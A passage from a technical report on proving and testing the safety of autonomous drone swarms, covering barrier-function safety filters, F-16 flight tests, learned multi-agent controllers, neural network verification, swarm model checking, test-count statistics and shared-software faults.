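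### Flight tests on an F-16

The most demanding flight tests of barrier functions took place on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for testing autonomous flight. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in September 2024, which they believe were the first such tests on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software.

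A fighter cannot stop in the air, so the filter needs a different way out. The team chose a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this turn now, and *h* is the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. It then blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × turn command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin disappears. This weighting replaces the usual optimisation, whose calculations are too slow for a detailed aircraft model.

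A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios and tried to break the limits. In one, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed towards the ceiling and then the floor. In others, the pilot flew towards a virtual fence, sometimes while descending towards an altitude floor. The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or the fence. It exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g because the team had capped the command instead of using a barrier function, and the aircraft's response overshot the command. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model of the actuators, the parts that turn commands into movement. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits because the software kept shifting control between the pilot and the backup.

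These results are good evidence that a barrier function can work on a fast, complicated aircraft even with a simple mathematical model, which in this case treated the F-16 as a point and ignored wind. There were too few tests to establish a low failure rate, since 14 successes in 14 independent trials would only support a rate below about 19%. The tests also do not show how the filter would perform with a neural network in control, although a pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in.

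The boundary results carry over to swarms better than the other results do, because a fence doesn't move and each drone can respect it without knowing what the others are doing. The same team had earlier used the method to stop a quadrotor flying at over 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a virtual fence. But no VISTA test involved a second aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work. In a swarm, each drone's safe commands depend on what its neighbours do, and a drone near the fence may have to cross it to avoid a neighbour. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) similarly argues that a swarm can collectively break mission rules in ways that no monitor on a single drone can detect.

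The closest outdoor evidence for groups comes from a different method, reachability analysis, which calculates where each aircraft could be in the near future. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports 140 vehicle flights, including six flights by a swarm of eight drones. The method verified safety in real time, and the paper concludes that its real-world success depended heavily on how well the algorithm's assumptions matched the hardware.

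### Very large swarms as densities

With thousands of drones, engineers may care more about crowding than about each pair. Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, describe the swarm as a density, a function that gives the share of the swarm per unit of space. The filter then adjusts a velocity for every point in space instead of a command for every drone. For a forbidden area, the barrier function is

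*H* = ε − (share of the swarm inside the area),

so keeping *H* at or above zero keeps that share at or below ε.

A barrier function can also have a separate value at every location, so a density limit can apply everywhere at once. Such functions belong to what mathematicians call a Banach space, hence the name. In one simulation, a swarm moved along a line through a stretch where no unit of length could hold more than 20% of the swarm. The filter slowed the swarm and spread it out before the stretch, and the swarm regrouped afterwards.

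Density limits give a much weaker guarantee against collisions than a pairwise filter. The collision constraint limits only the probability that two drones drawn at random are too close. With 1,000 drones there are 499,500 pairs, so even a probability of 0.01% allows about 50 pairs to be too close on average. A 1% limit for a forbidden area allows an average of ten drones inside it, so it would not keep a hospital's airspace clear. The model also assumes that drones can change velocity instantly. The version that runs on individual drones matches the theory only as their number grows without limit, and Gao and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. It would make more sense to use density limits to prevent crowding and a pairwise filter on each drone to prevent collisions.

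### What breaks the guarantee

The pairwise formula assumes exact measurements, instant reactions and known braking. Engineers can relax each assumption at the cost of speed. For the two drones in the example, with a measured distance of 25 metres, the highest safe closing speed changes as follows:

| Conditions | Highest safe closing speed |
|---|---|
| Exact positions, no delay, both brake at 5 m/s² | 20 m/s |
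| Both brake at only 4 m/s² | 18 m/s |
| Commands take effect after 0.2 seconds | 16 m/s |
| Each position is wrong by up to 5 metres | 14 m/s |
| 0.2-second delay and 5-metre position errors | 10 m/s |

The simplest way to allow for position error is to subtract the largest possible error from the measured distance between drones. Two errors of 5 metres in opposite directions use up half of the 20 metres available for braking. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo et al., 2020) offers a less cautious method, which keeps the drones apart with a chosen probability. It assumes only that the error has an upper limit, not that it follows a particular distribution. Neither method works if a spoofer pushes the error past that limit.

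**Delay.** A drone may keep accelerating towards its neighbour until a new command takes effect. The safe speed must therefore leave both drones able to stop even if they accelerate towards each other for the whole delay. The table's figure of 16 metres per second is calculated this way. The switching rule of Mehmood and colleagues applies the same idea to the time between decisions. An old message from a neighbour adds to the delay, so the safe speed depends on the radio network as well as the drone.

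A drone that cannot accelerate enough may have no safe command left. In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, Rahmadiansah (2026) simulated one quadrotor passing three obstacles. When the drone could accelerate by at least 0.75 metres per second squared in each direction, the filter always found a safe command. When the limit was 0.5, the filter found no safe command at 352 recorded moments, and the drone flew into an obstacle. This run also followed the planned route most closely, because the route passed through the obstacles and the drone barely steered away from them.

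Rahmadiansah's remedies are to react to obstacles earlier, fly more slowly or give the drones more acceleration. Engineers should also assume weaker braking than a new drone achieves, since wind and damage will reduce it. The successful runs came within about a millimetre of the permitted boundary. Filters that change commands as little as possible tend to let drones get this close, so any allowance for error must be built into the boundary from the start.

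A drone between two others may face conflicting constraints if it has to move left to avoid one and right to avoid the other. Each constraint can be satisfied alone, but no command satisfies both. Wang and colleagues handle this with emergency braking. They use a stricter barrier function that always leaves each robot enough room to stop completely, and a robot with no safe command brakes and waits until one exists. In a simulation with two robots, the stricter filter intervened for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary one. Quadcopters can brake this way because they can hover. Fixed-wing drones can't hover, so they would need another manoeuvre that is safe for the whole group, which is harder to find than a safe turn for one aircraft in empty sky.

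A safety filter can prevent collisions but leave drones deadlocked. Two drones that meet head-on may each brake for the other and then hover there, because every move towards their destinations would bring them too close. Wang and colleagues detect deadlock when a robot is stationary although its controller is commanding it to move. They then make every stuck robot veer to its left, so the robots circle clockwise around each other and get past. Random moves might not work, since two robots could keep choosing the same side.

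The traffic rule cannot help a robot that has no safe room to move, so that robot has to wait for the others to clear a path. Robots can also keep moving without getting closer to their destinations, and the filter cannot detect this because it has no information about the destinations. A stuck ground robot is only a nuisance, but a stuck drone eventually runs out of battery and comes down wherever it is, even though it never broke the separation rule.

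## Controllers learned from data, and how far their behaviour can be proved

A safety filter works with any controller, including a learned one whose behaviour has not been proved. But the filter needs an accurate model of the drone and enough room to act, and it covers only the limits that someone has written as a barrier function. Researchers have therefore also tried to prove properties of the learned controller itself, with mixed success.

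### Training together, flying apart

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several simulated drones learn at the same time. The usual arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution:

1. A simulator places drones, destinations and obstacles at random.
2. Many times a second, each drone's network receives only what that drone could sense or hear by radio, and outputs a command. The drones usually share one network.
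3. The simulator moves the drones and scores the result.
4. A second network, the critic, learns to predict each drone's future score. It can use the positions of all the drones because it exists only during training.
5. The training program adjusts the controller so that commands which turned out better than the critic predicted become more likely.
6. When the scores stop improving, engineers discard the critic and copy the controller onto every drone.

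In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a controller this way for drones that weigh 47 grams. The critic had exact distances to obstacles, while the controller has coarse range readings and the positions and velocities of the two nearest drones. The controller runs on a single-core processor with 192 kilobytes of memory.

### Why a penalty only controls the average

Suppose a drone earns 100 points for arriving and loses one point per second of flight. The direct route takes 60 seconds and has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden area. A detour takes 70 seconds and never enters it. With a penalty of 500 points for entering, the direct route scores 100 − 60 − 0.01 × 500 = 35 on average, and the detour scores 30. Training therefore favours the direct route, even though it breaks the rule on one flight in a hundred.

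A penalty above 1,000 points would make the detour better. But in practice every option usually carries some risk, and a huge penalty can teach drones to stay where they are. Rare breaches are also hard to learn from. If a controller enters the area on one flight in a million, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 training flights will contain no breach, in which case the penalty is never applied and its size makes no difference.

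Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the penalty with a limit on average constraint violation. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) points out that this bounds the expected total, not what happens in each state. An average limit of 0.1 seconds per flight inside the forbidden area would allow one flight in 1,000 to spend 100 seconds over a hospital if the other 999 stayed outside the area.

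Better scoring during training can still help a lot. Chiu and colleagues deducted points when the controller's commands differed from those of a barrier-function filter, which they used only in training. In a simulated task where eight drones swapped sides through obstacles, all eight arrived without a collision in 48% of runs, compared with 14% without the barrier terms. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because a version without either the barrier terms or the critic's memory reached 30%.

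Success rates per drone can also make a swarm look safer than it is. On an easier straight-line task, 97.5% of drones arrived safely in groups of eight, and the whole group succeeded in 88% of runs. With 24 drones, 88.2% of drones still arrived safely, but the whole group succeeded in only 16% of runs. If failures had been independent, the whole group would have succeeded in about 5% of runs. Failures therefore tended to occur together, as expected when each collision between drones involves two of them.

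Six real drones also flew through obstacle fields indoors and outdoors, with all computing on board and almost no collisions. These flights are better evidence of decentralised control than most laboratory flights, but there is no formal proof of how the drones will behave.

### Putting a filter around the learned controller

A filter limits every step instead of the average, provided the assumptions about braking, delay and position error described earlier hold. Its proof doesn't show that the network has learned to avoid anything, which matters if the filter fails. Gadipudi and colleagues used a standard learning method to train three simulated drones with a filter, then removed it. The drones collided in 98% of episodes. During training, the filter had corrected dangerous commands before they caused harm, so the training program scored those commands as if they were safe. An engineer should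 therefore not count a controller trained behind a filter as a second layer of protection.

### Barrier functions learned on a graph of neighbours

Engineers can write barrier functions by hand for simple models of motion. This is very difficult for drones with complicated dynamics and limited thrust, so some researchers train a neural network to act as the barrier function.

The best-known version for groups is *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024). It treats the group as a graph that links each drone to the drones and obstacles within its sensing range. One network computes the value *h* from a drone's part of the graph, and another computes the command. The networks accept any number of neighbours, so they also work in larger groups.

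Training needs examples of safe and unsafe states. Since drones may already be moving too fast to stop in time, the training program simulates the next stretch of flight and labels a state safe only if no collision follows. It then penalises the barrier network for giving a safe state a negative *h* or an unsafe state a positive *h*, and penalises both networks when *h* falls faster than the barrier condition allows.

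Zhang and colleagues proved that a single valid graph barrier function guarantees safety for a group of any size, provided that the drones start in the safe set, keep obeying the barrier condition, and each detect obstacles early enough to have a safe command left. However, they describe the trained network only as a "candidate" barrier function, and the proof requires a valid one. Training pushes the network towards the barrier condition at the states it samples, but nobody has checked the states in between.

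The team trained with eight drones and simulated more than 1,000. In the hardest environments, the success rate was over 55%, compared with less than 10% for their earlier method. They also flew a swarm of Crazyflies, palm-sized research quadrotors, which swapped places and docked on a moving target without colliding.

*Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) reports simulation tests of GCBF+ with increasing numbers of drones in a space of fixed size. The last column below converts the paper's percentages into numbers of drones.

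| Drones in the group | Drones that avoided every collision | Average number that collided |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 0 |
| 64 | 96.5% | 2 |
| 128 | 93.6% | 8 |
| 256 | 88.8% | 29 |
| 512 | 77.8% | 114 |

If the trained barrier function had been valid and the theorem's other conditions had held, every row would show 100%. In the larger groups, at least one of these requirements was not met. The proof that a single barrier function can work for any group size therefore does not show that this trained network does. Bousias and colleagues built in the fact that rotating or shifting the whole scene should not change whether it is safe, which raised the figure for 64 drones to 98.8%, again only in simulation.

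Other successors make training more flexible or the controller less cautious. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither a model of how the drones move nor an existing controller to start from. In three simulators, the method's safety rates matched those of the most cautious alternatives, but the evidence is experimental, with no proof about the trained network. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same method to train drones to carry a load together and moved the controller from simulation to real aircraft.

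Wang, Shu and colleagues addressed deadlock in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) by training the controller to account for the whole journey instead of only the next step. Their theorem likewise assumes that a valid barrier function exists, which their training encourages but does not guarantee. They trained with eight drones, simulated up to 1,024, and flew eight Crazyflies without a collision, including past a large moving obstacle of a kind absent from training. The flights tested decisions based on local information, but a PC on the ground calculated every drone's commands and sent them by radio. The flights therefore did not test whether the swarm could keep flying if it lost contact with the ground.

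### Proving what happens between the samples

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that a learned barrier function is valid. The proof uses sampled data and a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change from one state to a nearby one.

If a safety condition holds at a sampled point with a margin of 0.3, and its value can change by at most 2 per metre, the condition must also hold at every untested point within 0.15 metres. With enough samples, these neighbourhoods cover the whole region.

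Strong and colleagues use the sampled points as the corners of small triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and make the barrier function linear within each one. Such a function is equivalent to a common type of neural network. Their optimisation requires the safety condition to hold at each corner with a margin that grows with the size of the triangle. If it succeeds, it yields a set of states, each with at least one permitted command that keeps the system inside the set. The guarantee is not probabilistic, but it depends on the Lipschitz constant, and the proof fails if engineers estimate that constant from data and the estimate is too low.

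The experiments used systems that two numbers can describe, and did not include drone flights. A single quadrotor needs about twelve numbers, for its position, velocity, tilt and rotation, so a pair needs about 24. According to Strong and colleagues, dividing a space into these shapes becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, and recent methods reach 17. The method also proves only that a safe command exists, so a filter or a verified controller still has to select it. For now, this is a good way to certify a small component, such as one drone's altitude limit, but it is far from able to certify a swarm.

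### Training a controller to need no filter

A joint filter for a group has to know every drone's position and intended command, which defeats the purpose of decentralised control. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore use one only in training, where the controller learns to imitate the filter's corrected commands instead of learning from its own proposals. Because a filtered group never gets into near-collisions, the training program also generates some, computes the filter's command for each, and trains the controller to copy it.

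Their proof connects the quality of the imitation to safety. Let ν be the largest amount by which the controller ever lets a margin shrink faster than the filter would allow. If α is the constant in the barrier condition, then

*h* ≥ −ν/α

at all times. Small errors therefore don't add up over a long flight. With the paper's settings, α is 3 per second and drones keep a spare margin of 7.5 centimetres around obstacles. A drone that starts safely cannot hit an obstacle as long as ν stays below 0.225 metres per second.

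This theorem holds for drones that can change velocity instantly. It also needs a value of ν for states the drones have not yet met, but training provides only an average error over the states it sampled. To turn this average into a collision probability, the proof assumes that real flights do not visit any kind of state much more often than training did. The resulting bound is too loose to be useful for a whole flight. With the errors reported for one five-drone controller, it is roughly 1% to 5% for each twentieth of a second, so it passes 100% within seconds. That controller collided in 0.7% of test episodes.

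For drones that control their acceleration, which is closer to real flight, the proof includes an error term that can use up most of the safety margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore measured safety in simulation. Across both kinds of drone, their local-sensing controllers had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with one or three drones. By the rule of three, that supports a collision rate below about 0.17% in similar scenes. A controller trained with three acceleration-controlled drones had no collisions in groups of up to eight. With 20 drones in random layouts, 3.3% of episodes contained a collision. This figure is not comparable with those in the table above, which count drones instead of episodes.

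In 17 of 18 real flights with three or five Crazyflies, no drone touched anything. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow gap and the controller steered them into each other. Even if all flights were alike, one contact in 18 is only enough evidence to put the contact rate below about 24%. A laptop ran the controller, using positions from cameras in the room.

### Checking a finished network

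Neural network verification is a way of checking whether a trained network's output provably stays within limits for every input in a given range. For example, a verifier might check that the controller never commands acceleration towards a neighbour less than two metres away. The verifier may find a proof, find an input that breaks the rule, or run out of time.

Many networks consist of units, called neurons, that output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron might calculate 2*x* − *y*, with *x* between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1. The sum must lie between 1 and 4, so it is always positive and the verifier can treat the neuron as ordinary arithmetic. If the range included both negative and positive values, the verifier might have to examine the two cases separately. A network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so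 verifiers work mainly by finding tight ranges that rule out most of them.

In 2017, a Stanford team used a verifier called Reluplex to prove properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 neurons. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, has since included image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters. For these larger networks, verifiers usually check a local property, such as whether tiny changes to one image could change its label. A proof about a controller must cover a whole region of states and account for how the drone responds to each command. Uncertainty from each step carries into the next, so over many steps the range of possible states can grow too wide to prove anything.

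Network size alone is therefore a poor measure of what verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026. The controller in *LEARN* is tiny, with layers only 32 neurons wide. The number of drones that affect each other and the length of the flight make a swarm harder to verify than network size does. Many recent swarm controllers also use "attention", which weighs neighbours by importance and lacks the simple on-off structure that exact methods rely on.

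*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) cites work on exact verification of learned barrier functions, on software that generates and checks them automatically, and on conformal prediction, which uses test data to give a statistical bound instead of a proof. In the automatic approach, a verifier looks for a state that breaks the barrier condition, the training program adds that state to its examples, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none. The cycle may not finish, but if it does, the barrier is proved for the model of the drone.

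### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA launched Assured Autonomy in 2017 to address this problem for vehicles with learned components. It aimed for "continual assurance", in which engineers would prove what they could during design, monitors would check the assumptions during operation, and the assurance case would change as the system learned.

The programme helped pay for verification tools such as NNV and Verisig, which check a neural controller together with a model of the vehicle. It also supported monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data. In one demonstration, a network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft near the runway's centreline, and a monitor could slow or stop the aircraft when the network became unreliable. A later flight test used a learned collision-avoidance controller with runtime assurance.

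These results were useful for single vehicles and narrow tasks, but the programme did not produce a general method for proving a large learned controller safe, let alone a swarm of them. DARPA followed it in 2022 with Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which combines neural networks with explicit rules that are easier to check. A later programme, TIAMAT, deals with transferring controllers from simulation to reality and helped fund the work of Gadipudi and colleagues.

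### New conditions and retraining

A controller may behave very differently in conditions that differ from its training, such as a larger group. When Gadipudi and colleagues moved one controller from five drones and four obstacles to 16 drones and two obstacles, its average error in imitating the filter roughly quadrupled, and collisions rose from 0.7% to 16.3% of episodes. They suggest that drones could calculate part of this error during flight. A rising error could then warn of trouble before a collision, although it would not show how the drones should respond.

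Wind or a heavier payload can also invalidate the model behind a barrier function, whether the function is hand-written or learned. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that learns the disturbance during flight. Its filter is conservative while the estimate is uncertain and relaxes as data arrive. The guarantee holds with a stated probability if the disturbance and the flight path change smoothly enough, a condition that a gust might meet but a rotor breaking off probably would not.

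Even a small change in retraining can also alter behaviour that the usual tests don't cover. Gadipudi and colleagues trained controllers with a weight of either 100 or 10 on the reward for imitating the filter. Three drones in the training scenes never collided at either weight, so repeating only that test would not have revealed a difference. But groups of 16 collided in 1.3% of episodes at a weight of 100 and in 36% at a weight of 10.

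Flight statistics for the old network and proofs about its outputs therefore do not apply to the new one. A proof for a separate safety filter remains valid after retraining as long as the filter, the aircraft and the assumptions stay the same, which is a strong practical reason to keep the filter separate even when the controller seems not to need it. The military's own rules determine whether a retrained swarm needs fresh approval, but engineers must at least repeat the tests that involved the old network.

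Behaviour is harder to prove when controllers keep learning during flight. If each drone adapts to its own wind, damage and payload, fifty drones that took off with the same controller may soon have fifty different ones. Engineers could not test each version beforehand, so they would have to prove limits on the learning process itself or pass each controller's commands through a filter that the learning cannot change.

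## Checking the behaviour of the whole swarm

Most of the proofs and filters described so far apply to a single drone, or to a drone and its neighbours. But a commander is responsible for the whole swarm, which can go wrong even when every drone does what its designers intended.

### How safe drones can make an unsafe swarm

The alpha algorithm is a set of rules for keeping robots together. A robot drives straight ahead while enough other robots are within radio range. If it loses them, it turns round and drives back. Once it regains contact, it makes a random 90-degree turn and carries on.

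Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, give an example of a swarm that splits even though every robot obeys its rules and no rule is about splitting. Three robots start in the same place. Two drive east and stay in range of each other. The third drives west, loses contact and turns round. It then follows the other two at the same speed, so it never catches up.

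Limits on a group can also fail because they leave something out. Researchers at the University of Bristol study robots that fetch coats in a public cloakroom. Each robot avoids walls and other robots, but one or more can still block the fire exit, which their rules do not mention. Drones that never collide could likewise fill an air corridor that a rescue helicopter needs.

Engineers call such effects emergent behaviour. Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015) say in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* that emergent phenomena by definition cannot be reduced to the properties of the parts. That claim is a little too strong for the three robots, because their split follows from their rules and starting directions, but an inspector has to work through the interactions to find it.

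It is still worth checking single drones first. In *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019) verified the design of each vehicle and then checked the combined specifications of the group. Their projects covered large swarms of simple robots and small swarms of sea vessels.

### Checking every joint state

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and tests whether a condition, usually written in temporal logic, always holds. Simulation, by contrast, covers only the situations somebody chose to run. If the condition can fail, the model checker outputs a counterexample, a step-by-step path to the failure.

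*BehaVerify* (2026) applied model checking to a recreated version of a published controller for a single drone. It found that a low-battery event could mask a later critical-battery event, so that the drone failed to land. Model checking is exhaustive only for the conditions its users write, and an earlier tool had missed the problem because its users had written none about the battery.

The number of possible states quickly becomes unmanageable as the swarm grows. If each drone is always in one of 10 states, such as searching, returning or landing, 20 drones have 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

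If the drones are identical, it often doesn't matter which drone is in which state. "Drone 4 is landing and the rest are searching" is then equivalent to "drone 9 is landing and the rest are searching". The model only needs the number of drones in each state, and the number of ways to spread 20 drones over 10 states is

29! / (20! × 9!) = 10,015,005.

The same computer could check these in about a hundredth of a second. For 100 drones, counting how many are in each state reduces 10¹⁰⁰ joint states to about 4 trillion.

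Counting works only if the drones are interchangeable, the condition names no particular drone, and each drone has few states. Position alone can create too many states. On a map of 100 by 100 squares, each drone has 10,000 possible positions, and 20 drones still have about 10⁶¹ combinations after counting. The method therefore suits rules about drones' tasks, such as searching or landing, much better than rules about their positions.

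Learned controllers fit even less well, because a neural network responds to continuous measurements and may have memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) develops methods for several such networks acting together. According to the paper, earlier methods each had at least two of four limitations: handling only one agent, covering only a limited time, ignoring uncertainty in the surroundings, and requiring networks without memory.

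### Results for swarms of any size

Checking a swarm of 20 drones does not guarantee how a swarm of another size will behave. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, gives the example of a simple rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails when an eleventh joins. A military swarm changes size whenever it loses a drone, so a result for one size may stop applying during the mission.

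Parameterised verification treats the number of robots as an unknown. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, computer scientists at Imperial College London, started with robots that barely interact. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), they proved that checking as many of these robots as the condition mentions is enough. A condition about any two robots needs only a two-robot check, which took under 0.1 seconds. An ordinary model checker had not finished building a model of 90 robots after an hour.

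Swarms are harder to check when the robots influence each other. For the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid, the pair found a cutoff of three robots, which means that any condition their method covers has the same result for every larger swarm as it has for three robots. The condition that every robot keeps regaining contact failed for three, so it fails for every larger swarm too. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took 15 seconds. A direct check of five robots took 197 seconds, and a check of seven ran out of time.

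"Fails" here means that at least one possible sequence of moves breaks the condition. The result doesn't show how often that happens, which matters because an engineer might accept a split that occurs once in a million flights. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, extends the approach to probabilities, but its procedure cannot settle every case.

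Many useful group behaviours appear only in groups above a certain size. The procedure in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* finds a threshold for them in four steps:

1. Keep the robots that the condition mentions, and replace all the others with a record of which states contain at least one robot. The record leaves out how many, so it is no bigger for 2,000 robots than for 20.
2. List every sequence of events that this simplified model allows, and cut off loops once further repetitions could not affect the condition.
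3. Count how many robots it would take to produce each sequence. The largest count gives the threshold.
4. Check a full model with that many robots. The answer holds for every larger swarm.

For the beta algorithm, another set of rules for keeping robots together, the threshold was 16. The condition, that the robots eventually form one permanently connected group and know it, fails for 16 or more robots.

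Kouvaros and Lomuscio had not yet turned this procedure into software, and its last step could be demanding, because seven robots were too many for the alpha check. The guarantee also doesn't cover swarms below the threshold. If a condition held for 16 drones or more, a swarm of 20 that lost five would lose the guarantee, and somebody would have to check each smaller size separately.

The proof assumes that all the robots follow the same rules, have a finite number of states and communicate over a fixed range. It also assumes that they act in step and move on a finite grid whose edges join up, so a robot that leaves on the east side reappears on the west. The work on the alpha algorithm left out collision avoidance.

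*Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) examines robots that move between a finite number of places arranged in a circle. If the robots act in step, a program can decide whether a safety condition holds for every ring size. If they act at different times, as real drones do, the problem is undecidable, which means no program can give the right answer in every case. A program may still settle particular cases, and the paper identifies one class of algorithms for which it always can.

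The assumption that all members behave alike fails when some are damaged. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes a study in which the partial failure of a robot caused more trouble for a swarm than its total failure. A robot that can't move but keeps transmitting may hold its neighbours in place, while one that fails completely drops out. The survey also covers a method by Kouvaros and Lomuscio that adds faulty robots to the model until the condition being checked fails, which shows what share of faulty robots the swarm can tolerate.

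### Formal models, simulations and real robots

Each method leaves something out, so the Bristol researchers applied several to the same swarm. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) used five robots in a room 3.7 metres square. The robots wandered at random until they found one of three coat carriers, then took it to a deposit area. No robot was supposed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one at a time the amber zone around it.

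The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one that included friction and sensor noise, and 5 with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. The team then used the simulation data to build a formal model that counts the robots in each state, and checked about 55 properties with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

The swarm broke the fire-exit rule in both simulators and in the real room. This is hardly surprising, since nothing in the robots' rules referred to the exit. The differences between the detailed simulation and the real robots are more informative:

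| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The real robots ran the same code as those in the detailed simulation, but they crowded near the exit four times as often. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because the robots moved at random and there were few trials. Even so, an assessor who had only the simulation would have underestimated how often each kind of breach occurs.

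The formal check also depends on the simulations. PRISM checked every path in the model, but the team had built the model from averaged simulation data, so it would lack any behaviour that never appeared in the simulations. The methods agreed with each other, but because they were not independent, their agreement is weaker evidence that the results are correct.

The exercise improved the design by showing that robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than working, which could leave them busy without making progress. Abeywickrama and colleagues also suggest helping robots keep away from the exit by placing a radio beacon there.

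Few swarms get even this much physical testing. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* surveyed 330 papers that proposed new swarm methods. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% used more than three drones.

### How many test missions are enough

By the 3/*n* rule derived earlier, 300 independent missions without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If one mission fails, supporting the same claim takes about 470 missions in total, and changing the software to fix the fault would partly reset the count.

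Testing the swarm under varied conditions multiplies the number of missions needed. Five swarm sizes, four levels of jamming and three kinds of terrain make 60 combinations. To support a 1% claim for each combination separately, testers would need 18,000 clean missions, far more than they are likely to get on a military test range.

Safety targets in civil aviation are much stricter than 1%. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* uses a target of one hazardous failure per ten million hours for a drone. To show by testing alone that a drone meets this target, engineers would need 30 million hours without such a failure, which is 34 years of continuous flight by 100 drones. The target for a collision that involves several drones is a hundred times stricter.

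Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, makes the same point about cars, citing an estimate that it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to establish that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Hsieh proposes dividing the system, so that engineers prove that the coordination rules keep vehicles apart as long as each vehicle meets certain assumptions, such as staying inside its reserved airspace, and then test those assumptions vehicle by vehicle. This needs fewer tests because a single drone leaving its airspace is easier to provoke and measure than a collision in a full swarm. But the proof covers only the interactions that engineers have modelled.

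### Faults that strike every drone at once

If each drone in a sortie of 100 has a 0.1% chance of a fault, and the drones fail independently, the chance that at least one has the fault is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. But drones in a swarm usually run the same software, so a fault in the code is present in all of them. For example, *BehaVerify* found a battery fault that could make every drone in a swarm fail to land if they take off together with similar batteries, because they will run low at about the same time.

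The table compares the two extremes. In both cases, each drone has a 0.1% chance of failing on a sortie.

| | Independent faults | One fault that strikes all drones together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any drone fails in a sortie | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Drones lost when it happens | Usually 1 | 100 |
| Average losses per sortie | 0.1 drones | 0.1 drones |
| Chance that 300 test sorties reveal nothing | About 1 in 10 trillion | 74% |

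Testing is very good at finding independent faults, because 300 sorties by a swarm of 100 drones provide 30,000 separate trials, but they provide only 300 trials for a fault that all the drones share. A report of "30,000 drone flights without a failure" is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, unless there is reason to believe the drones would fail separately.

Calculations on paper can hide the same problem. The framework with the ten-million-hour target gives each drone two navigation channels, each of which fails about once in 10,000 hours. It multiplies the two rates to get a double failure about once in 100 million hours. This is right only if the channels fail independently. If just 1% of failures had a cause that disabled both channels, such as a shared programming error, a double failure would occur about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the target allows.

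Manufacturers could install different software on different drones so that an error in one version would affect only the drones running it. However, programmers working from the same faulty specification may make the same mistake. Mixed software also makes the swarm harder to verify, because counting and parameterised verification are easier when the drones are identical.

### Monitoring the swarm in flight

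Some faults will get past both proofs and tests, so engineers also check swarms during operation. *Swarm Mentality* (Kempa, Cramer and Frank, 2022) describes a system for this designed at NASA. An engineer writes one rule for the whole swarm, and software converts it into a monitor for each member. Each monitor reads its own member's data directly and gets the rest from messages.

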